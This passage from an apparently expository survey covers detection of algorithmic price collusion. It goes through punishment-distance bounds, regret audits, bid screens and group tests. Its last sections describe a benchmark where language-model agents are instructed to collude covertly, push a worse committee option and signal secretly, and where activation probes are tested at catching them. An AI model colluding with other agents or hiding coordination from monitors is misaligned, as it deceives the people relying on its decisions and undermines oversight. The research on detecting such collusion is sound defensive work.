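In a single round, that change can reduce i's expected payoff by at most R × D. To turn one distribution into the other, one has to move an amount D of probability between j's actions, and each unit moved changes i's payoff by at most R. Adding up the discounted rounds gives L ≤ RD/(1 − δ), and therefore

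D ≥ (1 − δ)L / R.

For a δ of 0.95, a loss of 2 and a payoff range of 1, the distance must be at least 0.05 × 2 / 1 = 0.1.

Real threats usually produce a distance much larger than the bound. For grim trigger in the pricing example with δ at 0.9, L is 15 − 10 = 5 and R is 2, so the bound is 0.25, while the actual distance is 1. With two rounds of punishment, the bound is 0.05. The bound is more useful for ruling threats out. If an auditor could show that the distance is at most 0.02, the punishment could cost the rival at most 0.02 × 2 / 0.1 = 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 the rival would gain by undercutting, so no such threat could be holding the price at 3.

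The proof covers two agents, a normal path without randomisation, and policies that do not change over time. It also assumes the auditor knows which rounds belong to a punishment. If the auditor looks only at the rival's last price, the two-round punishment gives a distance of 2/3 instead of 1, because the last low price of a punishment comes just before the return to a price of 3.

### Misclassified deviations and small samples

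In many markets it is unclear which prices count as defection, so an auditor may mislabel some rounds. Suppose that at most a share α of the rounds labelled as following a defection are mislabelled, and at most a share α of those labelled as following cooperation. Sivachandran and Paleja show that the measured distance is still at least the original bound minus 2α. In the example, this lower bound is 0.1 − 2α, which falls to zero when α reaches 0.05.

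That limit is stricter than it needs to be. Mislabelling mixes the two distributions, and another of Sivachandran and Paleja's proofs shows that the measured distance then equals the true distance multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With both rates at 0.05, at least 0.09 of the original 0.1 remains. The measured distance falls to zero only when the error rates add up to 1. Both results assume that, within each phase, labelling errors are unrelated to what the punishing agent does.

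Sampling error is a more serious problem. In their experiments, Sivachandran and Paleja estimated the distance from the last 500 rounds and counted a price as a defection if it was below the recent median. If a seller picks uniformly among 15 prices, regardless of its rival, and the auditor splits 500 rounds into two equal groups, the measured distance will average about 0.13, above the bound, even though the true distance is zero. Once prices settle, there may be hardly any defections to measure. An auditor who can query the policy directly, as the theorem assumes, avoids both problems.

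### Why a reaction is not proof of punishment

Sivachandran and Paleja describe the distance as both necessary and sufficient for detecting punishment, but their proof supports only the claim that it is necessary. The converse they prove concerns policies that already belong to a penal code. Among those, the distance is zero if and only if the code is trivial, meaning that its normal and punishment paths are the same. The proof does not show that an agent with a positive distance belongs to a penal code.

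Competing sellers react to each other's prices too. A seller in Calvano and colleagues' market might always charge the price that would earn it the most in the next round if its rival's price stayed the same. With a unit cost of 1, it would charge about 1.62 after its rival charged 1.82, and about 1.53 after its rival charged 1.60. (Sivachandran and Paleja give the cost as zero, but a Nash price of 1.47 implies a cost of 1.) The distributions of its prices in these two cases do not overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the highest possible value, even though the seller is not trying to punish its rival. In their experiments, Sivachandran and Paleja also required the agent's average price to be lower after a low price than after a high one, but this seller would pass that check as well.

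They use the distance mainly to prevent collusion. Their method, CURB, subtracts λ times the distance from an agent's reward during training. It also gives each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts and nobody retaliates. With λ at 0.2, the collusion index in the two-seller market fell from 0.88 to about 0.003. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. The theorem behind the method requires λ to exceed R divided by the bound. The bound is never more than 1, so λ must exceed R, which is about 1 in this market when profits are measured in units of monopoly profit. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experimental result at 0.2. The result also doesn't show that the distance identifies punishment, because the penalty applies to ordinary competitive reactions too.

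### Subtracting the competitive response

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) designed a forced-deviation test that allows for these reactions. Four agents traded in sixteen two-seller markets, which had the same demand as Calvano and colleagues' market but 33 possible prices. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set its price. The experiment randomised whether agents kept the same partner or changed partners at intervals, whether they could see their rival's prices, and whether they could send messages. Each of the eight combinations had five runs.

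At eight checkpoints in each run, Arslan and colleagues froze the policies of two pairs and let each pair settle from four different starting histories. They then forced one seller to a price four steps below its rival's and followed both sellers for 25 rounds. A step is about 0.023. They called a pair at a checkpoint collusive only if it met three conditions:

- from at least half the starting histories, the rival cut its price by at least one step and then recovered at least half of the cut within 25 rounds;
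- the collusion index was above 0.6;
- the two sellers' indices differed by less than 0.3.

Of the 640 cases, 54 (8.4%) met all three conditions, and in all 54 the sellers could see each other's prices. The second and third conditions guard against counting a competitive or one-sided outcome as collusion. The first condition would exclude grim trigger, because the rival never recovers.

To correct for competitive reactions, Arslan and colleagues calculated how a seller that maximised only its next-round profit would have responded to the same price cut. They subtracted this from the rival's actual response. The table shows averages for agents that could see their rival's prices. Responses are in price steps, added up over the 25 rounds.

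| Partner and messages | Collusion index | Raw response | Net response | Cases called collusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner, no messages | 0.67 | 6.99 | 3.61 | 23% |
| Changing partners, no messages | 0.47 | 4.85 | 1.40 | 17% |
| Same partner, messages | 0.70 | 3.47 | 1.69 | 26% |
| Changing partners, messages | 0.40 | 5.16 | −2.04 | 1% |

The raw response is a poor guide to collusion. It was larger in the last row than in the third, even though agents in the last row earned barely more than they would have by pricing at random (an index of 0.38). The response due to ordinary competition was about half the raw response in the first row and larger than the raw response in the last.

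The net response has weaknesses too. The agents' tables recorded past prices only in broad bands, and in 43% of trials the forced cut stayed within a band, so the rival could not detect it. The correction still subtracts a competitive response in those trials, which lowers the net response. Punishment that keeps the undercutter's price low also makes the competitive benchmark larger. A positive net response therefore suggests punishment, but a value near zero does not rule it out. Arslan and colleagues' planned test of whether keeping the same partner increases punishment was inconclusive, with an estimated difference of 1.48 steps (95% interval −1.50 to 4.75).

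### High prices where nobody can punish

Keeping the same partner raised profits. The collusion index was higher by 0.27 on average (0.20 to 0.35), and the difference was positive in all twenty pairs of runs. The gap was about as large in markets where agents could not see their rival's prices. The index there was 0.53 with a constant partner and 0.23 with changing partners, and average prices were 1.66 and 1.58, respectively. The pricing tables in those markets contained no information about the rival, so agents could not respond to an undercut, and a test for punishment would have found none.

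Most of these high prices were not in equilibrium. For agents with a constant partner, the forced cut was immediately profitable and went unanswered for 80% of the starting histories. A regret audit, which checks for missed profits, could therefore flag most of these cases.

Arslan and colleagues favour the explanation that the agents' estimates become linked. If one seller tries a high price, its partner earns more in the same round and raises its estimate for whatever price it was charging. Two agents that keep meeting can push each other's estimates upwards in this way without either reacting to the other. One test supports the idea that a constant partner matters. With only two agents, reshuffling always returns the same partner, and in plain Q-learning programs the effect then disappeared (−0.025, with an interval of −0.065 to 0.015). But only about half of the predictions made from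 this explanation were in the right direction. Agents that face several rivals may also simply learn to price against the average of them.

*The Illusion of Collusion* shows more precisely how sellers can reach high prices without threats. It studies *bandit* algorithms, which track how much each of their own actions has earned and use no information about rivals. The outcome in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on how the algorithms experiment.

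Suppose both sellers in the pricing example run the same bandit program, which makes no random choices. They start with the same information, so they choose the same price in the first round, earn the same profit, and therefore choose the same price in every later round. Each seller finds that a price of 3 earns 1.5 and a price of 2 earns 1. Neither ever observes what happens when one seller charges less than the other, so both conclude that 3 is better. *The Illusion of Collusion* proves that identical deterministic programs that try every action always end up this way.

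Programs that never stop experimenting at random learn to compete instead, provided that their behaviour eventually settles down. Their choices then become uncorrelated, so a price of 2 looks better to both. Programs that experiment at random for a while and then stop may either collude or compete. If they choose at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the better price, the probability of high prices falls exponentially with the number of rounds. If the randomness fades gradually, high prices are likely when the competitive profit is less than about a quarter of the collusive profit. In the pricing example the competitive profit is two-thirds of the collusive profit, so sellers whose randomness fades gradually would usually compete.

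High prices can also emerge when the programs differ or start at different times. In simulations, they did so in 41.3% of 73,000 games between two deterministic programs that explored to different degrees, and in 37.7% of 71,000 games in which one program started up to 99 rounds before the other. Random variation in demand is a greater obstacle to high prices. In a market with many prices, a deterministic program called UCB learned to charge the maximum when demand did not vary randomly, but generally charged much less when it did.

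### Whether high prices without threats are collusion

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. Arslan and colleagues take this view, which they attribute to Joseph Harrington, and so do not call the high prices in their hidden-price markets collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues likewise distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. They argue that the difference between their Q-learning programs and others in the literature is how the programs explore, and that those exploring at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

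The bandit results partly support this argument. Random exploration exposes a seller to the profits from undercutting, so high prices that persist despite a lot of exploration are more likely to depend on a threat of punishment. Random exploration does not guarantee this, however, because the agents in Arslan and colleagues' hidden-price markets also explored at random, though less and less over time, and still reached high prices without being able to punish. For a plain Q-learning program, the gap between constant and changing partners in those markets was still 0.77 after a million rounds.

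*The Illusion of Collusion* calls the high prices its bandits learn to set "naive collusion", but specifies that the term does not mean collusion in the legal sense. American courts often look for evidence of intentional coordination, such as communication or conduct against a firm's own interest, and a program that has no information about whether it has a rival provides no such evidence. A rule that stopped programs from responding to competitors' prices, or penalised retaliation, would leave these high prices in place.

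The distinction is also less clear for programs that are still learning. Suppose that a seller in the pricing example estimates its profit at 1.5 from charging 3 and at 1 from charging 2, and after each round moves its estimate for the price it charged 15% of the way towards the profit it just earned. If its rival undercuts three times in a row, its estimate for 3 falls to 0.92 and it switches to 2. The seller has no rule for punishing undercutting and no record of its rival's price, but persistent undercutting has still brought prices down. An auditor who turned off learning before the test would see no reaction.

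Customers pay the same whether or not punishment sustains the high prices, but knowing which is the case helps predict how long the prices will last and how to lower them. A seller with a better learning program can profit from undercutting a rival that never responds, whereas a credible threat of retaliation removes that incentive. A regulator could break up a punishment scheme by interfering with retaliation, but to prevent high prices that don't depend on punishment, it would have to change how the programs experiment or which rivals they face.

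## Auditing one agent's record for regret

When both sellers in the pricing example charge 3, each earns 1.5 per round but could earn 2 by undercutting the other. An auditor can look for such missed profits in one seller's record without seeing its rivals' prices or policies.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, base an audit on this idea. They treat a seller as non-collusive if its prices were approximately the best response to the conditions it faced, including its rivals' prices. A seller can meet this standard regardless of what the others do. The comparison takes the rivals' prices in each round as given, so it leaves out any retaliation a lower price would have provoked. High prices therefore count against a seller whether or not a threat of punishment sustains them.

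### Calibrated regret

*Calibrated regret*, also called swap regret, is how much more a seller would have earned per round by consistently replacing each price it used with the best alternative. For a seller with unit cost c, it is

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)],

where the sum runs over the T rounds, pₜ is the price charged in round t, and xₜ(p) is what the seller would have sold at price p in that round. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price, and must make the same replacement wherever that price occurs.

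Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 1 can charge 2, 3 or 4. Six of ten rounds are busy and four are quiet, and the seller can tell which is which. It charges 4 in busy rounds and 2 in quiet ones. The table shows invented sales and profits per round, given what its rivals charged.

| Price | Sales, busy | Profit, busy | Sales, quiet | Profit, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 (charged) |
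| 3 | 9 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 (charged) | 0 | 0 |

The seller earns 6 × 15 + 4 × 8 = 122. Charging 3 instead of 4 would have earned it 3 more in each of the six busy rounds, and replacing 2 with any other price would not have raised its earnings. Its calibrated regret is therefore 18/10 = 1.8 per round. The auditor doesn't have to know which rounds were busy, because the seller charged 4 in those rounds and 2 in the others.

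### Why one fixed price is too weak a comparison

A more common measure, *external regret*, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole record. In the example, always charging 2 would have earned 92, always charging 3 would have earned 116, and always charging 4 would have earned 90. All three are below the 122 it actually earned, so the seller's external regret is negative even though it overcharged in every busy round. Its good use of information in the quiet rounds hid the overcharging.

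*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that external regret can fail to detect collusion even when no seller has private information. In the market they construct, one seller uses a common type of learning program that rarely charges a price if another price would have earned clearly more in total so far. A rival can steer this program so that both sellers charge more than the equilibrium price in a constant fraction of rounds. Both earn more than in any equilibrium, yet each seller's external regret approaches zero.

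Two sellers cannot do this if both sellers' calibrated regret approaches zero. Their record then approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over combinations of prices in which neither seller would gain by changing its price, given what that price reveals about the other's. In the pricing example, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to charge 2. According to *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a general method converts programs with vanishing external regret into programs with vanishing calibrated regret, so the standard is achievable.

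Auditing only one seller isn't enough. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes earlier results showing that markets are fully competitive if no seller has calibrated regret, but that high prices can persist in equilibrium when one of two sellers uses a no-regret strategy. Hartline and colleagues (2025) reply that a seller who manipulates a no-regret rival into high prices must have regret itself, so auditing both sellers would catch the manipulator.

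### Estimating sales at other prices

A sales record shows what the seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 audit therefore requires the seller's program to choose prices at random and to record the probability πₜ(p) of each price in each round, along with the price drawn and the resulting sales. The auditor estimates sales at price p as

xₜ(p) / πₜ(p) if the seller charged p in round t, and 0 otherwise.

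Suppose a seller in the pricing example charges 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, while its rival always charges 3. When the seller charges 2, it sells one unit, and the auditor enters 1/0.1 = 10. In the other rounds, the auditor enters 0 for a price of 2. These entries average 1, the number of units the seller would sell in any round at a price of 2. The seller's regret is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

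If the seller never charged 2, every entry for that price would be 0, and the estimate would omit the regret for that price. The first version of the audit therefore requires every price to have a positive probability in every round. A program can comply by occasionally picking a price uniformly at random. With k prices and a minimum probability of π, it must do this in a fraction kπ of rounds, which adds at most kπ to its regret if the highest price is 1.

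Estimates for rarely charged prices are noisy, so the auditor adds an error margin. A seller passes if its estimated regret plus the margin is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. Hartline and colleagues give a sufficient number of rounds as

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where p̄ is the highest price and α is the acceptable probability of error. For the seller above, with r = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this is about 1.1 million rounds. (The proof in the 2025 paper needs a margin half as large as this number of rounds provides, which would take four times as many.)

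The formula is very cautious. The standard error of the estimated gain from replacing 3 with 2 falls to 0.1 after about 3,400 rounds. Because the margin is part of the pass mark, even an honest seller needs the extra data to pass. Suppose the rival charges 2, and the seller charges 2 in 90% of rounds and tries 3 in the rest. The seller's regret is only 0.1, but it would typically fail until it had about 490,000 rounds.

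### Assuming the worst about untested prices

A seller may have good reasons never to charge some prices. It might prefer 2.99 to 3.00, for example, or know from private information that a price would do badly. The 2025 audit allows for this by computing *pessimistic regret*, the highest calibrated regret compatible with the record.

The calculation assumes that a higher price never increases sales. Sales at an untested price therefore can't exceed sales at the nearest lower price that the seller might have charged in that round, and the auditor assumes they would have been equal. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes that a sale would have been certain. Skipping 3.00 therefore adds at most one cent per unit to the regret of a seller that uses 2.99.

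The new rule helps less when the available prices are far apart. Suppose both sellers in the pricing example always charge 2. Each sells half a unit per round on average, and the auditor has to assume that a seller would have sold just as much at 3. Each seller's pessimistic regret is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, although its true regret is zero. To pass, a seller would have to charge 3 occasionally.

Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can avoid this problem without passing some sellers that have persistent regret. Two markets that differ only in sales at untested prices produce the same record, so an audit that reliably fails such sellers must assume the worse of the two. The formula for the number of rounds stays the same, except that π is now the smallest probability among the prices the seller might have charged. If the seller has not recorded its probabilities, the auditor can estimate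 them from how often each price occurs, provided that the probabilities change slowly, though nobody has yet designed a test for this condition.

### When the auditor does not know the costs

If the auditor knows only a range for the seller's cost, both versions of the audit use the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. In the ten-round example, a seller with a cost of 1.8 would have had no regret. It would have earned 11 by charging 4 in busy rounds, compared with 10.8 by charging 3, and 1.6 by charging 2 in quiet rounds, compared with 1.2 by charging 3. An auditor who accepted 1.8 as a possible cost would pass the seller, but one who could rule out costs above 1.2 would find a regret of at least 1.32. In the pricing example, charging 3 against a rival who charges 3 causes no regret if the cost is 1 or more.

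Hartline and colleagues tested whether learning programs reach such outcomes without anyone misreporting a cost. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 chose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95 for a million rounds. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the audit would catch this seller if the auditor knew its cost well, but pass it if the auditor could not rule out a cost of 0.3.

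In this market, a price of 0.60 is the best available response to a rival charging 0.65 if the seller's cost is anywhere between about 0.21 and 0.31. More data would not help, because the seller's behaviour is optimal for a cost in that range.

The experiment compares the estimates with the threshold directly, without the audit's error margin. The programs tried each unusual price in only about one round in 1,900, so after a million rounds that margin would be about 150, in a market where no price exceeds 1. The full audit would therefore fail every seller. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and suggest using it in online markets with very frequent sales. For the cost problem, they recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry. When a third party supplies the pricing program, a regulator could also require that party to log the cost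 the seller enters.

### Screening bids when costs vary

Economists developed a related method for public contracts, where the lowest bid wins. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, noticed that winning bids in Japan tend to have few losing bids just above them, so a winner could often have asked for slightly more and still won.

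A bid counts as competitive if it is the best choice in that auction given what the firm knows. Firms may have any private information, and their costs may differ between auctions and be correlated with each other. But the outcome of one auction must not affect future costs, which rules out firms that are short of capacity or learn by doing the work.

Under these assumptions, a 1% increase in a firm's bids should reduce its chance of winning by at least about 1%. Otherwise, its expected revenue would rise while its expected costs fell or stayed the same, so bidding more would be profitable whatever the work cost. This part of the screen therefore requires no cost data.

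The data covered about 7,100 city auctions from 2004 to 2018 and 78,000 national ones from 2001 to 2006. Besides the missing close bids, Chassang and colleagues found that bidding 2% less would have increased firms' chances of winning by 349% in the city auctions and 307% in the national ones. Lower bids would therefore have raised profits on average unless costs were above roughly 97% of the original bid.

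In the supplement to their paper, Chassang and colleagues show how to turn such figures into an upper limit on the share of bids that could be competitive. If firms win 10% of the time and would have won just as often by bidding 1% more, the limit is 90%, before allowing for sampling error. The limit is generous because a firm that expects to lose has no reason to change its bid. Considering higher and lower bids together can tighten the limit, because low costs help explain why a firm did not bid more and high costs help explain why it did not bid less, but a firm's costs cannot be both low and high for the same bid.

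Evidence from known cartels supports the screen. Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms of rigging bids in the national auctions. In three groups, the gap near the winning bid disappeared after the investigation began. It remained in the fourth, whose members at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. But Chassang and colleagues warn that a firm can fail the tests without colluding.

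The screen requires every firm's bids so that the auditor can work out who would have won at a different bid. Hartline and colleagues' audits need only one seller's record and make few assumptions about demand, but they require random pricing and assume that the seller's cost never changes. A seller whose costs rise halfway through the record could fail the audit even if each of its prices was right at the time.

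### Regret when information is hidden

These audits suit imperfect monitoring because rivals' prices matter only through their effect on the audited seller's sales. If the sellers in the pricing example cannot see each other's prices, an auditor with one seller's record can still estimate how much that seller would have sold at a price of 2. Because no buyer appears in one round in ten, the regret for charging 3 when the rival also charges 3 falls to 0.45, and the estimates are noisier.

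The seller's information is harder to take into account. If a seller knows which rounds are busy but charges the same price in busy and quiet rounds, its record does not show that it knew. Calibrated regret compares its prices only with alternatives that also charge the same price in both kinds of round. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers can keep prices high by ignoring information, just as they can by acting as though their costs were higher.

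The audits also assume that a price affects only the current round's profit. In many partially observable stochastic games, the price also changes the state, for example by using up stock or attracting customers who return later. A seller that gives up profit today to earn more next month could show regret without colluding.

### Coordination without regret

Sellers can coordinate on outcomes that leave none of them with regret. Suppose two sellers each choose one of two towns to serve. A seller earns 5 if it is alone in its town and 1 if both choose the same town. If they secretly agree to take one town each, neither could have earned more by switching. Both would pass the audit even though they agreed to divide the market.

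Xu and colleagues argue that the audit can also miss bidders who coordinate the random part of their bids. Honest bids in their model include unexplained variation that causes some regret, and in their simulations coordinating that variation reduced regret. A threshold lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass the colluders. They checked this for a range of settings but have not proved it in general. The argument also assumes that the variation is error. If it were instead a sensible response to private information, the honest bidders might have little regret and the auditor could set a stricter threshold.

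Firms may also change their behaviour to pass a test. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms whose bidding stopped failing a test for bid-rigging after an intervention. Their evidence suggests that the firms were still colluding and had started to hide it.

### Regret from poor learning

But high regret may only mean that a program learns badly. Hartline describes a program that always picks the action with the best total payoff so far. If payoffs alternate in the wrong way, it picks the losing action every time, even though sticking with either action would have won about half the rounds. Its regret is about half the maximum payoff, even if it has no rivals. Any program that makes no random choices can do this badly in the worst case.

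High prices in a market do not establish whether sellers are colluding, either. An audit would flag many of the sellers in Arslan and colleagues' hidden-price markets, but it could not establish whether the cause was an agreement or poor learning.

Hartline and colleagues (2025) consider this acceptable for a rule that all pricing programs must satisfy, because good programs are readily available and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one. That is a reasonable argument for requiring sellers to replace programs that fail, but a much weaker one for accusing them of collusion, particularly when they have too little data to pass.

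## Finding a colluding group whose members are unknown

A regret audit examines one agent's record, and collusion tables and correlation tests evaluate pairs of agents. But collusion can involve more than two agents, and an auditor seldom knows which ones to examine. The fourteen agents in the poker experiments form 91 pairs but 2¹⁴ − 14 − 1 = 16,369 groups of two or more, and thirty agents form more than a billion such groups.

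### Testing many groups at once

If an auditor tests 91 honest pairs at the 5% level, about 4.6 of them will fail on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. The auditor flags a pair only if its p-value, the probability that an honest pair would score at least as high, is below 0.05/91, or about 0.00055. The chance of any false alarm among the 91 pairs is then at most 5%. If the auditor tests all 16,369 groups, the limit is about 0.000003.

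When the auditor corrects for testing many groups, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold is 1.64 standard errors above the honest average for a single test, 3.26 for 91 tests and 4.52 for 16,369. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, the auditor needs 2.7 times as much data for 91 tests as for one, and 4.6 times as much for 16,369. As the number of groups grows, computing a score for each one becomes impractical long before the statistical correction does.

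An auditor who only wants to decide whom to investigate can tolerate some false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.1k/m. It then flags the first k pairs. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 10% of the flagged pairs will be honest.

Neither correction helps much if the auditor is wrong about how honest agents behave. Among the Ethereum block builders, honest pairs required a threshold 20 to 32 times as high as the one based on chance alone. Correcting for all 741 pairs would have raised the chance-based threshold by a factor of only about 2.3.

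### Coordination that no pair reveals

Pairwise scores can also miss a group altogether. Suppose A, B and C each choose heads or tails. A fourth player pays each of them one chip if the number of heads is even, and collects one chip from each if it is odd. When the three choose at random, nobody gains on average.

Now suppose that A, B and C agree on their moves in advance. A and B play randomly, and C plays heads whenever exactly one of them does. The number of heads is then always even, so the fourth player loses three chips in every round. Yet any two of the three moves look like independent coin tosses, with zero mutual information. An auditor has to look at all three together to see that A's and B's moves determine C's. A collusion table based on random play would show the fourth player's loss, but it would assign all of it to whichever of the three moves the auditor entered last.

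A more common problem may be that each pair's score is too weak to stand out. Suppose five agents collude, and each of their ten pairs scores on average 1.5 standard errors above the honest mean. Each pair is unlikely to reach the threshold of 3.26. But if the errors are independent, the sum of the ten scores averages 4.7 standard errors above its honest level, which exceeds even the threshold for testing 16,369 groups.

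### Clustering a hit matrix

One way to combine pairwise data is to cluster it. *Soft Play Detection in Shooter Games Using Hit Matrix Analysis* (Laasonen and Smed, 2015) clusters such data to look for soft play, in which players deliberately go easy on an ally. In the game it uses, eight synthetic players compete to collect pills and can briefly freeze each other with a ray. The *hit matrix* records how often each player hit each of the others.

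Because allies seldom hit each other, Laasonen and Smed treated two players as close if there were few hits between them. They kept only each player's k closest neighbours and tried four clustering algorithms. Mutual nearest neighbour clustering, one of the two that worked best, starts with each player in a separate cluster. For each player, it ranks the others by closeness. It then scores each pair by adding their ranks in each other's lists, so two players who are each other's closest neighbour score 1 + 1 = 2. Finally, it repeatedly merges the clusters with the lowest average score.

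They ran 50 games in each of six settings with colluders. The table shows the average number of wins per player, calculated from the differences in wins they report.

| Players | Two colluders: wins per colluder / other player | Three colluders: wins per colluder / other player | Colluding group found by the best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical skill and strategy | 11.0 / 4.7 | 9.3 / 4.4 | In most games |
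| Varied skill and strategy | 7.5 / 5.8 | 7.7 / 5.4 | In most games, slightly less often |
| Varied, and colluders often shoot each other | 5.5 / 6.5 | 6.0 / 6.4 | No |

In the last row, where detection failed, the colluders won fewer games than the others, so there was little successful collusion to find. They did improve their ratio of hits made to hits received, which would matter in a game that rewarded it. The poker method also failed to detect colluders who were too weak to profit.

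The successes are also less impressive than they look, because Laasonen and Smed counted a success whenever the colluders formed one of the clusters. They left open how to choose the right cluster or decide whether anyone was colluding. Mutual nearest neighbour clustering often put the colluders in the largest cluster, whereas community detection, the other successful algorithm, put them in the smallest. Both algorithms worked best when k was one less than the number of colluders, which an auditor would not know. The method also ignores skill, so a player who rarely hits anybody because of poor aim can look like an ally of every other player.

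### A single test for all groups

Instead of testing each group separately, an auditor can test whether any group at all is colluding, as Rose and colleagues do.

If there were only one possible group, and the auditor knew how its collusion would affect the data X, the best test would use the *likelihood ratio* p₁(X)/p₀(X), the probability of the data if the group colludes divided by the probability if nobody does. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects collusion more often.

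When the group is unknown, the auditor can use the group that explains the data best. The *generalised likelihood ratio* is

Λ(X) = max p_G(X | θ) / max p₀(X | θ₀),

where the upper maximum runs over all groups G and all the ways θ in which their collusion might affect the data, and the lower one over all the ways θ₀ in which honest agents might behave. Alternatively, the auditor can average over the groups:

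Λ(X) = Σ π(G) p_G(X) / p₀(X),

where the weights π(G) add up to 1. This version assumes that the auditor knows the distribution for each group. An auditor with no reason to suspect one group more than another gives each a weight of 1/(2ⁿ − n − 1).

Suppose agents A, B, C and D have suspicion scores of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Honest scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and collusion raises the mean to 2. The natural logarithm of a group's likelihood ratio is the sum of 2s − 2 over its members' scores s. The four agents contribute +3, +1, −1 and −3, so the group of A and B has the highest ratio, e⁴ ≈ 55. The average ratio over all 11 groups of two or more agents is about 8.

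The maximum ratio and the averaged ratio need separate thresholds, each chosen so that honest agents rarely exceed it. The threshold for the maximum applies to the highest ratio among all groups, so it already corrects for the number of groups. When nobody is colluding, the averaged ratio has an expected value of 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The exact 5% threshold is lower, and the auditor can find it by simulation.

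### Why no test is best for every group

Rose and colleagues know of no test that is the most powerful against every possible group, and they think it likely that none exists. When scores are independent and normal, there is no such test, because the best test against A and B adds up their scores, while the best test against C and D adds up C's and D's.

Even among tests that treat all agents alike, the best one depends on how many agents collude and how strongly collusion affects their scores. Suppose there are 100 agents with normally distributed scores, and the auditor uses either the highest score or the sum of all scores. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the chances of detection are as follows.

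| Colluders | Increase in each colluder's average score | Test of the highest score | Test of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 standard deviations | 95% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.6 standard deviations | 19% | 91% |

The same applies over time. The auditor should look at the most suspicious round if agents collude rarely but conspicuously, and add up the evidence from all rounds if they collude slightly in every one.

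Testing after every round creates another multiple-testing problem, because honest agents will eventually exceed a fixed threshold by chance. Rose and colleagues propose keeping a running product that starts at 1. After each round, the auditor computes a p-value p for that round and multiplies the product by

(1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the running product by 0.64, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 4.45. If the agents are honest and each p-value is valid whatever happened in earlier rounds, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Starting from 1, two rounds with a p-value of 0.01 bring the product to 19.8, so the auditor would need slightly more evidence to reach 20. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale testing of this procedure to future work.

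### Scores from activations

All of this requires a suspicion score for each agent. Rose and colleagues get theirs from *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something about a language model from its activations. They record each agent's activations in the middle layers of the network at the end of its public message, and train the probe to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. The trained probe assigns a weight to each activation. An agent's score is

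s = z · d,

the weighted sum of its activations z, where the list of weights d has been scaled to length 1.

They then combine the agents' scores in five ways. Two are generalised likelihood ratio tests if scores are independent and normal. *Peak suspicion* is the highest score, which is the right statistic if collusion shows in only one member of the group. *Deception split* assumes that two of four agents are colluding, and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. In the example with agents A to D, it is 2 − 0 = 2. It does not change when all four scores rise equally, whether the cause is a new task or collusion.

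The other three have no such derivation. The *asymmetry probe* combines the deception split with the scores' mean, variance and range. *Sorted concatenation* trains a classifier on all the agents' activations, ordered by score. *Activation alignment* measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

The independence assumption is doubtful for agents that read and respond to the same conversation. The auditor also needs access to every agent's activations, which a company running its own models would have but an outside regulator usually would not.

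### The benchmark

To test these methods, Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark with three parts. They train the probes on the first part, a set of 50 committee decisions in fields such as medicine and finance. In one decision, a hospital's largest benefactor wants a particular patient to receive a liver. For each decision, four agents discuss two options and vote. All four are honest in one version, while in the other, two are told to push the worse option and can plan in a private channel. Rose and colleagues kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and showed signs of coordinating.

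The second part has six types of task with different structures, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. The third has 20 collusive and 20 honest sessions of a card game, in which the colluders covertly signal to each other in public conversation. The probes were not trained on either part.

Rose and colleagues report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows results for two of the four models they tested. The last column comes from a separate experiment on collusion without instructions.

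| Method | Covert signalling, Qwen3-32B | Covert signalling, GPT-OSS-20B | Six other task types, Qwen3-32B | Uninstructed, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Deception split | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
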